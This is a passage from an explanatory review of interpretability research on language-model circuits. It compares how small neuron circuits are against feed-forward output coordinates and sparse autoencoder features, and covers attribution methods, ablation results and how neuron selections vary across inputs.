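With RelP, about 200 neurons came close to both ideals. Arora and colleagues ran the same tests on the coordinates of the feed-forward layers' outputs, the attention layers' outputs and the residual stream, and on features from sparse autoencoders. With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of feed-forward output coordinates, but somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. With RelP, circuits of neurons and circuits of autoencoder features were about the same size. Comparing neurons with output coordinates gave similar results in two Gemma 2 models.

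The difference between neurons and output coordinates arises because each neuron, a single unit in the layer's hidden activations, adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the layer's output. This vector is the neuron's row of the matrix W₂, and it usually has nonzero values in many coordinates. Ablating one neuron therefore changes the residual stream along a single direction, but usually changes many of its coordinates.

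In a second task, Arora and colleagues asked an instruction-tuned version of the model for the capital of the state containing a given city. Rescaling a single neuron changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. So the neuron strongly influences the answer, but amplifying its activity doesn't test whether the model needs that neuron.

The figure of 200 neurons needs qualification. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two word positions as two nodes, and they leave the attention layers working when they test neurons. Their sentences also follow fixed templates, so average activity preserves much of what the sentences have in common. The circuit mainly has to supply the difference between singular and plural, not everything the model needs to process a sentence. They also acknowledge that their larger circuits contain too many neurons for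 a person to interpret easily.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports that neuron circuits vary greatly from one input to the next. Li and Subramani selected the top 10% of neurons by attribution for each example in six tasks and five models. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of about 4% of the circuit for a single example. When they used attention heads and whole feed-forward layers as the units instead of neurons, the figure was 78% to 89%, depending on the attribution method.

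On most tasks, ablating the small sets of shared neurons still did more damage than ablating random sets of the same size, and it harmed the task they were found on far more than other tasks. The circuits of heads and layers were much less specific, because different tasks shared many of the same components. But the selection of neurons also depended on the method. Only 16% of the neurons chosen by either integrated gradients or RelP were chosen by both, so neither method gives a definitive list of the neurons a task uses.

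These results contradict the general claim that neurons are the wrong unit of analysis. In Llama, ablating a small set of neurons removed nearly all of the margin that depended on feed-forward neurons, so the weak effects of ablating selective neurons in other studies may come partly from how researchers chose the neurons. The results don't show that neurons are better than directions, because Arora and colleagues did not test a direction fitted to grammatical number. Removing such a direction and the 200 neurons separately, from the same model and on the same sentences, would show which removal reduces the margin more and which does less harm to other tasks.
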